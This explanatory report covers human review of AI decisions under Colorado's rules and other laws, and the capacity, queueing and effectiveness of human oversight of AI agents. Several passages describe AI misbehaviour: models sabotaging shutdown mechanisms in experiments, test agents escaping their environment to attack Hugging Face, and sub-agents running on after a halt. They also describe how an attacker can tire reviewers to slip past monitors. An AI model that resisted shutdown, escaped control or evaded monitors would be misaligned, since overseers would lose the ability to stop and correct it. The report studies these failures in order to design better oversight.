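The Act requires the deployer to designate someone with authority to approve, modify or override the decision, according to Duane Morris' *Colorado’s Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions* (2026). The statutory definition also requires this person to have sufficient training and to consider the relevant primary evidence available. In a tenancy case, this evidence would include payslips and the former landlord's email, rather than the agent's summary of them.

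The August draft also requires that, whenever feasible, the reviewer be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. It bars upper management from steering the reviewer and requires the company to protect her from retaliation. Her training must cover accurate and objective decision-making, the information the system considered, and enough of the subject to recognise when more evidence would help. She must understand the subject better when the consequences for the applicant are more serious.

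Under the draft, "ADMT may not assist" in the review, so a company cannot have a second agent confirm the first one's refusals. The ban may be less strict than it looks, because the Act excludes tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information. A reviewer could perhaps use software to sort a long file, though she would be unwise to rely on a summary by the agent whose decision she is reviewing.

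The reviewer first has to decide what kind of review could change the outcome. The department illustrates this with a company that uses software to decide whether to renew leases:

- In one case, the software counts rental violations of which the tenant has been cleared. Checking the software would not help, since it never had that information, so the reviewer must consider the tenant's evidence.
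- In another, the data is correct and shows a tenant who always paid on time, but the software still predicts that she will not pay. The reviewer must then audit the software. The company can repair it and repeat the decision, or decide afresh from the evidence.

In a third example, about a shop's credit card, the reviewer confirms that the software worked and that the customer's credit score was below the card's threshold. She does not have to examine the rest of the customer's circumstances.

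That example suits a system with a fixed threshold. An agent that weighs references and payslips has no threshold to check, so "it functioned as expected" could mean little more than that it produced an answer without an error message. Running it again is not a reliable test either, because it could refuse the same application twice and accept it once, and the draft does not indicate which result should stand. For most refusals by an agent, the reviewer would therefore do better to decide from the evidence.

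The response must state the reviewer's decision, the type of review, the factors she considered and her reasons, which must be specific to the evidence. The company must acknowledge a request within 10 days and answer it within 45 days of receiving it. It must also record the reviewer's identity, training and authority, the times of the review, the evidence she had and a written justification. A company would find it hard to defend its reviews if the record showed that a reviewer opened 60 files in ten minutes.

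### When a company may decline a review

Under the August draft, whether a review is commercially reasonable depends on seven factors that the company must weigh together:

- the type of review required;
- the magnitude of the harm;
- whether the outcome is reversible;
- the value of examining the primary evidence;
- the company's size and capacity;
- the marginal cost and technical feasibility of the review;
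- the availability of qualified reviewers.

The company has to prove its case with specific evidence. If the outcome is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, the draft presumes a review is reasonable unless the review is technically or financially impossible or could not change the result.

The department treats losing a lease as such a denial. Refusing a new applicant is less clearly one, because she may find another home the same week, so the company would probably argue that the presumption does not apply. It would then have to rely on the factors, and cost is the easiest of these to estimate.

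If the company receives 2,000 applications a day and its agent refuses 60% of them, that is 1,200 refusals. If 5% of those applicants ask for a review, and each review takes 45 minutes, the 60 reviews take 45 staff hours a day. The table compares this with two heavier workloads, assuming that a reviewer works 7.5 hours a day.

| Share of refusals reviewed | Reviews a day | Staff hours a day | Reviewers needed |
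|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 45 | 6 |
| 15% | 180 | 135 | 18 |
| All | 1,200 | 900 | 120 |

At $40 an hour, six reviewers would cost $1,800 a day, or 90 cents per application. A company of this size could hardly claim it cannot afford this. A landlord with one office and no spare staff would have a better case, partly because it may have nobody independent of the original decision to review it.

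The share of people who request a review could rise quickly if applicants use AI tools to write their requests, or if a fault in the agent produces a wave of odd refusals. If a company received 60 requests a day but had only two reviewers, who could complete 20 a day between them, the queue would grow by 40 a day. After about 23 days, new applicants would wait longer than the 45-day limit.

### The October draft and the adopted rules

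The interim draft of 6 October responded to more than sixty comments. Its main change was the new test of material influence. It also clarified the duties of companies that supply parts of a system and, in the department's view, made the rules on disclosures and human review more workable. The reviewer could come from inside or outside the company, according to National Law Review. The draft kept the requirement to pause an adverse outcome, where possible, while the company corrects the data.

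The department adopted its rules in November, but they were not yet final at the start of December. Moore & Van Allen list the remaining steps: the Attorney General issues a formal opinion, the department files the rules and the opinion with the Secretary of State, and the rules become final 20 days after publication. To be final by 1 January, they would have to be published by 12 December.

The adopted rules specify when a company can decline a request for human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*. They also expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection, so the right can extend to people who already have a loan. The August factors help explain the department's thinking, but a company that wants to refuse a review in January must rely on the adopted wording.

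### Objections from both sides

On behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw complained that companies would see the final rules only shortly before they took effect. He asked for at least twelve months after publication, a grace period, or staged dates that began with the duties that have the greatest impact, such as human review. The department had offered only a statement that the Attorney General would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw is right that such a statement is not binding.

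The Act partly addresses this complaint. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), only the Attorney General can enforce it, and until the end of 2030 he must generally notify a company of an alleged violation and give it 60 days to fix the problem before he seeks penalties. A company that forgot to set up a review process in January would therefore have time to do so, but this would do little for a tenant who had lost a flat in the meantime.

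Crenshaw also criticised the lack of any figures on compliance costs. According to the Colorado Attorney General's rulemaking page, anyone could request a cost-benefit analysis, but only within five days of the proposal's publication. An analysis would have been useful because the cost of human review varies so much with company size and the number of requests.

Financial firms were mainly worried about duplication, and some said at the October hearing that Colorado's disclosures could repeat or conflict with federal rules on credit refusals and credit reports, as Legal 500 reports. The August draft had already let a lender use its federal notice if it added the information Colorado requires and sent it within 30 days. That removes most of the overlap in the notices, but lenders would still face the cost of human review, since neither of the federal laws gives a refused borrower a general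 right to have a person reconsider the application.

EPIC, a privacy organisation, joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay in filing comments that called for stricter rules, and its lawyer Kara Williams testified at the hearing. The case for strict rules is stronger in Colorado than it would be in a state where people could sue. A Colorado tenant who receives a perfunctory review has no right under the Act to take the company to court, so she has to rely on the Attorney General to act.

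Participants at the hearing also disputed whether a review should count as meaningful because of its quality or because it changed the outcome. Under the August draft, a full reversal "indicates that human review was meaningful". But a reviewer could reverse every refusal without reading a file, and a careful reviewer could confirm a correct refusal. Reversals are better evidence over many cases. If a reviewer has confirmed all of the last thousand refusals, the Attorney General has good reason to examine how that reviewer works.

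### Appeal rights elsewhere

In California, businesses must generally let people opt out of automated decision-making for a significant decision, but one exception applies if they offer a human appeal instead, according to Taft's *Reminder* (2026). The person who hears the appeal must know how to interpret the system's output, must consider it with the other relevant information and must have authority to overturn the decision.

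Most large businesses will probably prefer appeals to opt-outs. If 5% of the property company's applicants opted out, its staff would have to assess 100 applications a day from scratch, including those the agent would have accepted, whereas with appeals they would review 60. Applicants might prefer the opt-out, because it spares them a wrong refusal by the agent.

That test also limits who can appeal. An applicant has no appeal in California if a careful manager used an agent's score and refused her, but she may have one in Colorado.

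Under Minnesota's privacy law, in force since July 2025, a person affected by profiling that contributes to an important decision can question the result, learn the reason for it and, if feasible, learn what they could have done to get a different one. If the data was inaccurate, they can have it corrected and the decision re-evaluated. The law does not require a human to do the re-evaluation, and it does not cover job applicants.

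In the European Union, Article 22(3) of the GDPR applies when a firm makes a solely automated decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented. The person then has at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. If a specific law authorises the decision instead, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Under the data protection authorities' guidelines, the reviewer should meet much the same standard as a person involved in the original decision, and also consider anything new the affected person supplies. The firm normally has a month to respond and can take up to three in complex cases.

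Article 22(3) has no exception for reviews that are not commercially reasonable, and it does not expressly require the reviewer to be independent. Its main weakness is that it does not cover decisions in which a person played a real part, even if that person made a mistake.

The GDPR also gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. In February 2025 the Court of Justice applied this right in the case of an Austrian woman who had been denied a mobile phone contract because of a credit assessment. It held that the firm must explain, in a way she can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that a complicated formula is not enough. The Court suggested that it could help to say how different data would have changed the result. A company could do this for an agent by changing one fact and running the application again, though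 it would need several runs to be confident of the answer.

Article 86 of the AI Act goes further in one respect, because it also covers decisions that a person made based on a system's output. A person can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. This right applies only to the high-risk uses in Annex III, except critical infrastructure, and only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An applicant rejected by the retailer's recruitment agent could use it. Annex III does not list private housing, so a tenant might not be able to use it unless the agent's checks amounted to evaluating her creditworthiness.

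Article 86's start date is also uncertain. This year's amendments postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. A claimant could argue that it has applied since August 2026, while a deployer would reply that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed classification rules take effect in December 2027.

| Law | What a refused person can ask for | Main limit |
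|---|---|---|
| Colorado's ADMT Act | Reasons, correction and a human review | Review only where commercially reasonable |
| California's privacy regulations | An opt-out, or a human appeal if the business offers that instead | Only if people had too little part in the decision |
| Minnesota's privacy law | Reasons, correction and re-evaluation | No right to a human reviewer |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Human intervention and a chance to contest | Solely automated decisions |
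| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation | No right to a new decision |

### What an appeal cannot reach

In Colorado the company has 30 days to explain why it refused an applicant, and the August draft would give it another 45 to answer a request for review. An applicant who asks on the day she receives the explanation could therefore wait 75 days, by which time somebody else will probably be living in the flat. The draft requires the company to pause an adverse outcome "where possible", which works well for a lease that has not yet ended. For a new tenancy, the company would have to keep the flat empty. At a rent of $1,500 a month, 45 days would cost it about $2,250, and it would surely argue that a pause is not possible. The draft does not require it to offer the applicant the next vacant flat if she wins.

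Most people who receive a wrong decision may never ask for a review. If one in ten of the 1,200 daily refusals is wrong, 120 people a day have grounds to complain. Even if a fifth of them complain, well above the 5% assumed earlier for all refusals, 96 wrong refusals a day would remain. A reviewer may discover that the agent misreads foreign payslips, and the company can then fix the fault. But the draft provides for reconsidering the case of the person who asked, and does not require the company to contact others affected by the same fault.

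Some people cannot appeal because they do not know that an agent made a decision about them. An agent that searches professional networks for candidates may pass over a qualified engineer who never applied, and she will receive no notice or refusal. Someone who does apply will also receive no explanation if the company concludes that its agent's output did not materially influence the decision.

Agents also take many actions that are not decisions about a person. The tenancy agent might email an applicant's current landlord for a reference before she has told him that she is moving out, and he might then decline to extend her lease. Even if the agent accepts her application, she has been harmed, and the agent has made no adverse decision to review.

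Colorado also excludes several kinds of decision, including routine operations, marketing, cybersecurity and fraud prevention, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026). If a bank's AI agent freezes an account for suspected fraud on a Friday evening, the customer probably has no right under the Act to have a person review the decision, even if she cannot buy food that weekend.

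## Why a person cannot check every action

An appeal comes after the harm, so a firm might prefer to have someone check every action before it takes effect. Simple arithmetic shows how feasible this is. Suppose an online shop runs 200 AI agents to handle customer orders, and each agent makes 120 tool calls an hour, such as looking up a parcel, changing an address, paying a refund or writing to a customer. These figures and the error rates are invented, but any firm can put its own numbers into the formulas.

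### Checking everything

The number of people who must be at work at any moment is:

staff needed = actions per hour × seconds per check ÷ 3,600

The 200 agents together make 24,000 tool calls an hour. At 20 seconds a check, the shop would need about 133 people checking without pause. To do this day and night, it would have to employ about 600 people who each spend 37.5 hours a week checking actions.

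Twenty seconds is also a short time to judge a refund. A person has to open the order, read what the customer wrote and check whether the amount is right. At a minute per check, the shop would need 400 people working at once.

The shop needs fewer people if its agents wait for approval, because waiting slows the agents down. An agent that spends 30 seconds on each action and then waits 20 seconds for a person completes 72 actions an hour instead of 120. The shop would need 80 people to keep up, but its agents would do 40% less work.

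### Checking what a monitor flags

Most of the agents' actions are harmless, so the shop could have software screen them all and pass only the suspicious ones to a person. Such a monitor will miss some harmful actions and flag some harmless ones. Suppose 0.1% of the 24,000 actions an hour are harmful, which is 24. Suppose also that the monitor flags 90% of these and 1% of the rest, and that the staff reviewing the flags recognise 70% of the harmful actions they see.

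flags per hour = 24 × 90% + 23,976 × 1% ≈ 261

harmful actions that pass = 24 × 10% + 24 × 90% × 30% ≈ 9

Only about one in twelve flagged actions is harmful, because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by a thousand to one. Reviewing each flag for five minutes takes about 22 people, and nine harmful actions an hour still get through.

Having people check every action would do little better. If the 133 checkers also recognised 70% of the harmful actions, seven an hour would get through, so the 111 extra people would stop fewer than two more an hour. Each checker would have 20 seconds for each action instead of five minutes. If haste lowered their success rate below 63%, the shop would stop fewer harmful actions than with 22 people and a monitor.

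The staff bill depends heavily on how often the monitor flags harmless actions:

| Harmless actions flagged | Flags an hour | Share of flags that are real | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 46 | 47% | 4 |
| 1% | 261 | 8% | 22 |
| 5% | 1,220 | 2% | 102 |

A monitor that correctly clears 95% of harmless actions may sound good, but it would take almost as many people as checking everything.

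It is hard to know which row a real monitor belongs in. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) tested one on 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as deleting files or releasing software. Fixed rules scored the risk of the clear cases, and a language model scored the rest. To catch every dangerous action, the monitor had to flag practically every safe one too. At one strict setting it flagged 88% of the safe actions, and at a looser one 26%. Turan chose mostly hard cases, so a shop whose agents mainly look up parcels should see far fewer false alarms.

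The 0.1% is also open to doubt, because people may not agree on what is harmful. In the same study, Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The cautious one labelled 45 of the 125 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. Their agreement scored 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Human reviewers might agree more or less, but before the shop could measure anything, it would still have to decide, for example, whether a refund without a receipt is harmful.

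### Reviewers who tire

The 70% success rate is also unlikely to stay the same all day. Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to 20%. Under these assumptions, the safest policy sent 64% of the 125 actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending all 125 actions to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through.

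As Turan acknowledges, the study assumed the fatigue that produces this result and did not measure it in real people. Experiments on how often real overseers miss errors are a better guide to the size of the effect. But the simulation shows why a reviewer's success rate should not be treated as constant. In the shop, each of the 22 reviewers handles about 12 flags an hour. If their success rate fell from 70% to 20% over a shift, the number of harmful actions that pass would rise from 9 to about 20 an hour.

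An attacker could exploit the same weakness by tiring the reviewer with many harmless requests before sending a harmful one. In Turan's simulation, when the monitor used its strict setting, the harmful action succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. At the looser setting, the attack failed until the attacker had sent about 100. So a shop that makes its monitor more cautious may become easier to attack.

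### Flags that wait in a queue

The shop needs at least 22 people to check its 261 flags, but hiring only 22 would be a poor choice. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of teams that check AI output, defines a team's load as the rate at which tasks arrive, multiplied by the human time each one takes, divided by the team's capacity. For a team of 22, the load is 99%. Flags arrive unevenly, so a team with almost no slack falls behind in every busy spell and rarely catches up.

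*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for enforcing rules on agents while they run, applies a standard formula from queueing theory to this problem:

average wait = chance that a new flag has to wait ÷ (flags the staff can handle per hour − flags that arrive per hour)

The gap in the denominator shrinks as the load approaches 100%, so the wait grows steeply. The table uses the shop's figures.

| Reviewers | Load | Average wait | Flags still waiting after 10 minutes |
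|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 104% | Grows without limit | Eventually nearly all |
| 22 | 99% | 21 minutes | 61% |
| 23 | 95% | 3 minutes | 6% |
| 25 | 87% | 38 seconds | Under 0.1% |

One more reviewer cuts the average wait from 21 minutes to three. Actual waits would probably be longer. The formula treats flags as independent, but a fault in a shared model would make many agents go wrong at once. It also treats reviewers as interchangeable, but *Queue & AI* notes that the bottleneck is usually a few senior people. The shop might have only two who can judge a suspected fraud.

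Some actions cannot wait long for human review. *SARC* calls the time within which an action can be undone without growing cost its reversibility window, and treats human review as too slow if the expected wait is longer. In its worked example, an agent needs a manager's approval to place a purchase order of €50,000 or more, and the system refuses the order if nobody decides within 600 seconds. The table assumes that every flag waits until someone handles it. If the shop's system also refused flagged actions after 600 seconds, the queue could not build up as it does in the table, and 22 reviewers would leave only about 1.5% of flags unopened, or four an hour. A sudden burst of flags would leave many more unopened.

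Refusing actions that nobody has reviewed in time is still a better default than approving them, because automatic approval would remove review when the agents were producing the most alarms. But refusal is safe only when inaction does no harm. If a customer corrects her address an hour before her parcel leaves and the change expires in the review queue, she will lose the parcel.

### Stopping an agent in time

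The shop could let its agents act and rely on stopping them when something goes wrong. How much damage is done by then depends on three delays:

actions before the halt = actions per second × (time to notice + time to decide + time to halt)

Some agents are much faster than those that handle the shop's orders. Suppose one updates two customer records a second and begins to overwrite phone numbers. An overseer notices after 60 seconds, takes another 30 to decide and presses the stop button, which takes effect five seconds later. In those 95 seconds the agent has changed 190 records.

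Removing the stop button's delay entirely would save only ten records, while noticing the fault in five seconds instead of 60 would save 110. An order-handling agent that acts once every 30 seconds would have taken about three actions in the same 95 seconds, but all 200 agents together would have taken more than 600.

People can take much longer than a minute to notice a fault. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only days later.

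Perez also studied how often people stop harmful AI systems. Two language models from different companies independently coded about 1,400 reported incidents, and nobody stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 that Perez kept. In those cases, people mostly lacked the technical means to stop agents and physical systems such as vehicles. The database collects incidents of harm, so it will tend to omit cases in which someone stopped the system in time, and it cannot be used to estimate how often stopping works.

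### Actions that nobody can take back

The formulas give every harmful action the same weight, so a wrong label on a parcel counts as much as a payment to a thief. Nine wrong labels an hour are a nuisance, but staff can correct them the next morning. Nannini and colleagues give four examples of irreversible actions: sending emails to third parties, making payments, changing live databases and releasing code to live systems. An agent can do any of these through an ordinary tool call.

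Whether an action can be undone also depends on more than the action itself. An agent might copy a shop's customer list into a folder and then share the folder with a supplier. The shop can undo both steps until someone at the supplier downloads the list.

Undoing an action takes work, even when the shop can do it. If restoring each of the 190 phone numbers takes five minutes, the repair takes nearly 16 hours. The shop can do it much faster if it kept a copy of the old records and can restore them all at once.

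### Stopping without a safe state

Halting an agent can cause harm, a problem engineers have long known from chemical plants. Perez explains that a plant keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so cutting the power can cause the release that operators wanted to prevent. Trained operators therefore shut the plant down in a set order until it reaches a safe state. Even when a court halts work because of imminent danger, US workplace safety law allows the firm to stop "in a safe and orderly manner".

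Suppose one of the shop's agents merges duplicate customer accounts. It copies the orders to the account that will remain, moves the credit balance and deletes the other account. If the overseer stops it after the first step, the customer has the same orders in two accounts and could get two refunds for the same order. A better stop function would let the agent finish or undo the current merge before halting. This delays the halt, so the shop would also want a way to stop the agent immediately when letting it continue is more dangerous than leaving a merge half done.

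Perez points out that tasks an agent has scheduled and instructions it has sent may also take effect after it halts. If the agent has told a warehouse to ship 40 parcels the next morning, the parcels will leave unless someone calls the warehouse.

### Sub-agents

Many agents start other agents and hand them parts of a job. If somebody stops only the agent in charge, its sub-agents can carry on with nobody able to see or govern them, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026).

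The records agent might have started five sub-agents that each change two records a second. If the sub-agents keep running for ten minutes after the overseer stops the main agent, they change another 6,000 records, compared with the 190 in the original calculation.

Reid and colleagues recommend that the main agent pass a shutdown on to its sub-agents. As a backup, each sub-agent should have a time limit, and the platform should cap how many sub-agents can run and how many actions they can take. With a limit of two minutes from when they started, the five sub-agents could change at most 1,200 records, even if the shutdown failed. The platform should also enforce the withdrawal of a permission during a task, because if it checked an agent's rights only at the start, the agent would keep them until it finished.

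### Harm spread over many steps

Both ways of checking actions rest on the idea that each action is either harmful or not. Reid and colleagues describe harm caused by many actions together, each of them reasonable on its own. The office vending machine lost money this way, and a monitor that examined one sale at a time might have had nothing to flag.

Software that follows the whole sequence of actions can do better. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor caught about 95% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they occurred. For an order-handling agent that takes 30 seconds per action, that is nearly two minutes' warning, which may be enough for an attentive person to step in. For the records agent it is less than two seconds, so the warning is useful only if the monitor can pause the agent without waiting for a person.

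### The critique of stop functions and rollback

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that two familiar remedies, kill switches and rollback, will work on agents. A kill switch shuts a system down when a certain event occurs, but somebody has to foresee that event, which will often be impossible when an agent works in new situations. Rollback returns a system to an earlier state, but it needs a clearly defined safe state, which may not exist after an agent has taken consequential, irreversible actions. They consider Article 14(4) of the AI Act naive because it assumes that people can halt agents and reverse their actions.

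The argument about triggers is the weaker of the two. An overseer can press a stop button for a reason that nobody foresaw, although she will be slow. An automatic trigger can also respond to a symptom whose cause nobody predicted. An alert on the rejection rate would have done this in the benefits office, where nobody expected the data service to change its format. The shop could likewise pause any agent that pays out more than $2,000 in refunds in an hour, but this trigger would miss an agent that paid the usual total to the wrong customers.

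Rollback works for only some actions, but a firm can change some of the others to make it work. If an agent wrongly ordered 190 refunds of $40 before it stopped, the shop would lose $7,600. If the shop's bank sent refunds only after an hour's delay, staff could cancel all of them. The shop could instead limit the agent to one refund a minute, and would then pay at most two, or $80, in the 95 seconds before the halt. Neither measure requires anyone to foresee what will go wrong. Reid and colleagues make a similar distinction between actions. They suggest leaving low-risk, reversible ones to automated rules and reserving human oversight for those that are irreversible, have a high impact or affect outsiders.

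This answers much of the critique, but, as Gardhouse and colleagues also mention, oversight reduces the value of letting an agent act on its own. Customers would wait longer for refunds, and an agent that has to block a stolen card cannot wait an hour. For some actions neither measure is enough. Nobody can make a recipient forget an email, and a single email may disclose a patient's diagnosis. An owner can buy back shares that an agent has sold, but Perez notes that unwinding a completed trade is slow, costly and incomplete.

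Another objection is that an agent might resist being stopped. In experiments that Perez describes, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Those scenarios were artificial, and the rate was about 16% in a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations. Perez answers that a model can only request an action, which other software carries out, so the firm can stop the agent by withdrawing its passwords or cutting its connection, whatever the model does. This is a good reason to keep the stop function outside the agent, but these measures fail if the agent has found another way out, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

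Nannini and colleagues read Article 14 of the AI Act as allowing actions to be checked afterwards, unless the provider's risk assessment finds that irreversible results would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must then build in control at the time of the action, such as a confirmation prompt, an undo function where technically feasible, or limits that the deployer can adjust. On that reading, if an agent can't return to a safe state after a certain action, its provider can still comply by making the agent ask a person first or by not giving it the tool for that action.

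## How well people oversee AI systems in practice

The calculation for the online shop assumed that reviewers recognise 70% of the harmful actions they see. In recent experiments with AI agents, people caught between 14% and 60% of the problems researchers had planted. The share they caught depended partly on how common and visible the problems were and how many requests people had already dealt with.

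Most of this research concerns programmers, who were the first to use agents heavily. None of it covers overseers appointed under the AI Act, because the Act's oversight duties do not apply yet.

### What developers check and what they skip

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers who used coding agents at work, 12 of them daily. The three researchers work at Microsoft, as did 12 of the 17 developers.

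The developers did most of their oversight before and after a run. Beforehand, some listed files that the agent must never delete, agreed a plan with it and split large jobs into small ones they could test separately. Afterwards they reviewed the code. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. The researchers suspect that the small tasks made watching seem unnecessary. Developers who did notice a problem midway found it hard to steer the agent back. One usually stopped the agent, rewrote the instructions and started again.

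Developers checked agents' code more carefully when more depended on it. One developer approved every line that would go into a larger system, because colleagues would expect an explanation of how it worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

Reviewing took a long time because the developers had not written the code themselves. A correction could also change other parts of the code, so they had to review it all again. To save time they used four shortcuts:

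- They judged the work by the plan, assuming that the agent had followed it.
- They treated code as correct if it passed its tests.
- They skimmed the results and the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they did not know well. One developer had released a feature in a programming language that he or she had not known a month earlier.

Dhanorkar and colleagues defend these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. Interviews cannot measure how many errors the shortcuts let through. The developers were heavy users at well-resourced firms, and the researchers expect other people to find oversight harder.

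### Testing the shortcuts

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when people rely on passing tests. The researchers gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills six small tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that made an automatic test fail in two, and contained an error that the test missed in the other two. The researchers told participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, try their own examples and question the agent.

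The overseers readily spotted the errors that made a check fail, but they corrected only 28 of the 71 hidden ones, or 39%. When they missed a hidden error, they still rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five in 34 of 43 cases. Their average confidence was almost the same whether or not they had caught the error. A deployer therefore learns little from an overseer's assurance that everything looks fine.

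More skilled programmers corrected more of their hidden errors. The six beginners corrected 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The groups are small, but the pattern suggests that an overseer's knowledge of the work matters more than familiarity with agents. The fourth shortcut is therefore risky, because people rely on the agent most where they are least able to notice its mistakes.

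Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden error and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the error, but participants also spent a larger share of their time without typing on the tasks where they caught it, presumably reading or thinking. A firm that judged its overseers by the number of clicks in a log could therefore wrongly conclude that a careful reviewer was idle.

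Four of the six tasks contained an error, far more than an ordinary user would expect. This may have made participants suspicious, so in this respect the experiment probably overstates how well people would find errors in a real job. But participants had little to lose, and a professional who has to maintain the code afterwards might check it more carefully. The experiment also does not measure whether people stop a harmful action in time, because the errors were faults in finished code.

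### How people respond to approval requests

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked the user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate alone does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if only one in a thousand were harmful. More revealingly, the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, and the user has only one to read.

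Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for an experiment that they knew only as a coding study. At one point in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier requests. The simulated reviewer in Turan's study started out perfect and took dozens of reviews to become that unreliable.

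Anthropic published these results to support its commercial decision to make an automatic check the default for many users. That check blocked 89% of the same commands. The company chose the commands, and the testers worked in a prepared environment with no projects of their own to protect. An accountant approving payments from her own firm's bank account would probably be more careful than the testers behind the 13.6% figure.

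*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, provides independent evidence of the same habit, though without comparable numbers. Participants described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were in a hurry. Some also described agents doing more than they were asked while staying inside the allowed workspace, a mistake that a request for permission to use a folder would not reveal.

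Approval requests are often uninformative. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most requests in use show a single line of raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and found that missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not make the effect clear. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. The study covers only reports of problems, so it does not show how often review works.

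### Approving less and interrupting more

Many users eventually stop approving actions one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

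Interruptions nearly doubled among experienced users, but more than 90% of turns still ran without one. Anthropic sees this as a change from approving each action to watching and stepping in. The Decoder, a news site, reported the same figures under the heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often", which is also a fair description.

The figures do not measure whether people interrupted at the right moments. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical information or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interruptions like these are mostly about getting the job done, and experience may not make users better at noticing harmful actions. People who reach 750 sessions are also unlikely to be typical users, because those who distrusted the product had probably left by then.

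In Anthropic's data on other companies' agents, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Only 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 calls in a sample of almost a million. These figures are rough because Claude classified the calls and Anthropic could not see what its customers' staff checked later, so the actual amount of review may be higher.

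### What low detection rates do to a monitor

In the shop calculation, nine harmful actions an hour got past the monitor and the reviewers. If the reviewers refused only 13.6% of the harmful actions they saw, as the testers did, about 21 of the 24 would get through, so approving by habit would cancel out most of the monitor's benefit.

The shop could instead let the monitor block everything it flags. Only two or three harmful actions an hour would then get through, but the monitor would also block about 240 harmless ones. With reviewers, probably between nine and 21 harmful actions an hour would get through, because one in twelve flagged actions is harmful and people who know this should be more alert than the testers were.

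In Anthropic's experiment, people would have added very little to the automatic check. They refused only six dangerous commands that it had allowed, which would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89% to 89.6%. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

It also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions manually and in 2.4% of those under automatic review. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because a model graded the sessions and users chose which mode to work in.

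### Rules written by ordinary users

Programmers may always be a minority of agent users, so it matters how well other people oversee agents. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email and travel. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for what the user had asked. The other seven went beyond the request, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet or reading private messages.

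One group approved or refused every action. It blocked the seven unrequested actions 59.6% of the time and allowed the necessary ones 94% of the time, taking about eight seconds per decision on average. A second group reviewed only the ten actions that an AI model had passed to it, including all seven unrequested ones, and blocked the unrequested ones 53.9% of the time.

A third group set rules before the day began. For each of four categories (spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and private information), participants chose whether the assistant could act freely, had to ask first, or must never act. This group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions.

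The rules failed mainly because people used them to put off decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were later asked about. The group that decided on every action individually approved only 40%. Yan did not establish the reason for this difference, but writing the rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the danger. The few "never" rules blocked all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered.

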